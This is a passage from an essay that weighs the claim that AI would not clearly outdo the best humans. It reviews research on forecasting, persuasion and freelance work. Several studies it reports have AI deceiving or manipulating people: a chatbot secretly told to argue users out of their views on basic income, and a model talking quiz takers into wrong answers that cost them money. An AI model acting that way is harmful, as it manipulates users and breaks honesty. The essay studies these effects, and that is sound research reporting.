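Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it raises some fair objections. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked alone and under time pressure, although they are known to do best in teams, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.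 Metaculus doesn't test teams either, since it takes an average or median of its professionals' separate forecasts without having them argue with each other first.

Some AI systems had also been copying the market. When GPT-4.5 received the market's forecasts along with the questions, it submitted the market's exact number for 26 of the 122. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked whether ForecastBench's entrants beat the market prices they could have copied. By August, 442 had done worse and none had done reliably better. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median.

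We would expect that result if market prices were already near the irreducible error, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. But we would also expect it if the test had too few questions to detect a modest improvement, or if most entrants relied heavily on the market price.

### Has the forecasting prediction held?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of the best human forecasters, and so far that prediction has held. They never denied that AI would catch up, and it has, but it is not clearly ahead in either test.

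In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander treats the prediction as a good test of a wider question. If AI stops improving once it reaches the level of the best people, there may be something special about that level, but if it keeps improving, we should expect the same in other skills. He thought the answer would start to become clear within a year and should be decisive within two. The bots gained about 19 points on the professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and only one more by summer. This could be the start of a plateau, though the latest change is well within the margin of error.

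Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changes his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). He used to think that forecasting depended mostly on judgement, which people acquire from living in the world. He now suspects that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

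If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to say that people's slowness is irrelevant in most areas. Some forecasting error looks irreducible only because nobody has time to do the research that would reduce it. Nobody has yet shown that doing this research makes AI much more accurate than a good team of people, but using AI for it does make good forecasts far cheaper.

AI still seems to be behind on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that the experts he spoke to still thought superforecasters were better at them.

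### Debaters and canvassers

The results on persuasion are less favourable to the idea that people are near the limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows the average change compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

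| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters had the skill and incentive to do well. They included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for luck.

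The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. A conversation with the AI contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers restricted its speed and length, that number fell to about 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this tie in their defence. If typing speed counts as a minor human weakness, like limited patience, then the best people are as persuasive as AI once we allow for it. But nobody outside an experiment has to slow an AI down, and a political campaign that uses text messages will care how many minds it changes. People also type slowly for the same reason they read slowly. So the claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion is false for typed conversations about policy.

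When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

### Does giving to charity count?

People give up nothing when they change their opinion about a policy, so such changes don't test the prediction about self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

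The AI was therefore more than three times as effective as professionals at their own job, although canvassers normally speak to people instead of typing. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. The objection is fair, because someone who gives 50 pence to help children may be glad they did, and has hardly acted against their own interest in the way that makes people worry about AI.

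In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to a real test. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a person or a language model argued for a particular answer. The model was better than the human persuaders at talking people into wrong answers, which reduced the quiz takers' earnings. However, the human persuaders were online workers with a bonus for success, not trained professionals. The sums were also small, and the quiz takers believed they were choosing the right answer.

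This suggests the prediction may fail, but nobody has properly tested it. That would require skilled human persuaders and a request participants would clearly regret accepting. Researchers can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings, so the best evidence may eventually come from records of fraud.

### Eight weeks of hints

However good an AI is at arguing, it can't argue people out of an opinion they never discuss with it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version throughout, and some of these had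 one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which was within the margin of error. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

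One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This explains only part of the difference, because even among people who did receive the covert arguments, these passing remarks had an estimated effect only about a fifth as large as that of the sustained argument in the open conversation. Participants who used the covert version were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

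Velez and colleagues' result supports the everyday observation that being clever doesn't make people listen. The AI was very persuasive when it had someone's attention but had almost no effect otherwise, which makes the result a more serious version of Cegłowski's story about Hawking's cat. The study did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it did not compare AI with people.

This finding may not apply to other political chatbots. The researchers told theirs to be subtle and did not train it specially to persuade, and a company could make one that people choose to talk to. Even a shift of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

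### Freelance projects

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against judging AI by exams, arguing that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble the work professionals do. They made no numerical prediction from this, but it is a reason to look at a test made from real work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken its freelancer about eleven hours. An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The agent's score is the percentage of projects that pass.

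The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The conclusion that AI could do almost no open-ended work, if drawn from the first result, was correct for only about a year.

A client could not yet rely on Fable 5.2 without checking its work. If its successes were independent, it would complete five projects in a row to a professional standard only about 1 percent of the time. The index also leaves out much of what makes jobs difficult, such as working in a team or talking with a client to find out what they want, so it can't show whether people will keep specifying and overseeing the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

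The index also can't provide evidence of superintelligence. A project passes if it is as good as the freelancer's, so even a score of 100 percent would show only that AI had matched ordinary professionals, though it might do so much faster and more cheaply. But the scores are evidence against the idea that AI is progressing only on problems with answers a computer can check.

### How well people have predicted AI

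Many people have strong feelings about what AI will soon be able to do, and these can be checked against what happened. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

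Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most people, but he also guessed too low. He predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best models had reached 94 percent by September. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year.

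These misses are also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about irreducible error. If forecasters were making the best use of what they knew, their forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. When nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, some of the error is probably avoidable. But these forecasts were not independent. Revenue, mathematics scores and prize problems all depend on how fast AI improves, so one surprise about that could have made them all wrong.

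Eighteen months is also a short record. I. J. Good expected too much when he forecast an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and a forecaster who assumed that AI would always beat expectations would eventually make the same mistake. Todd's scores are a good reason to distrust a confident feeling that AI will not do some particular thing in the next year or two, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will ever be vastly more intelligent than people.
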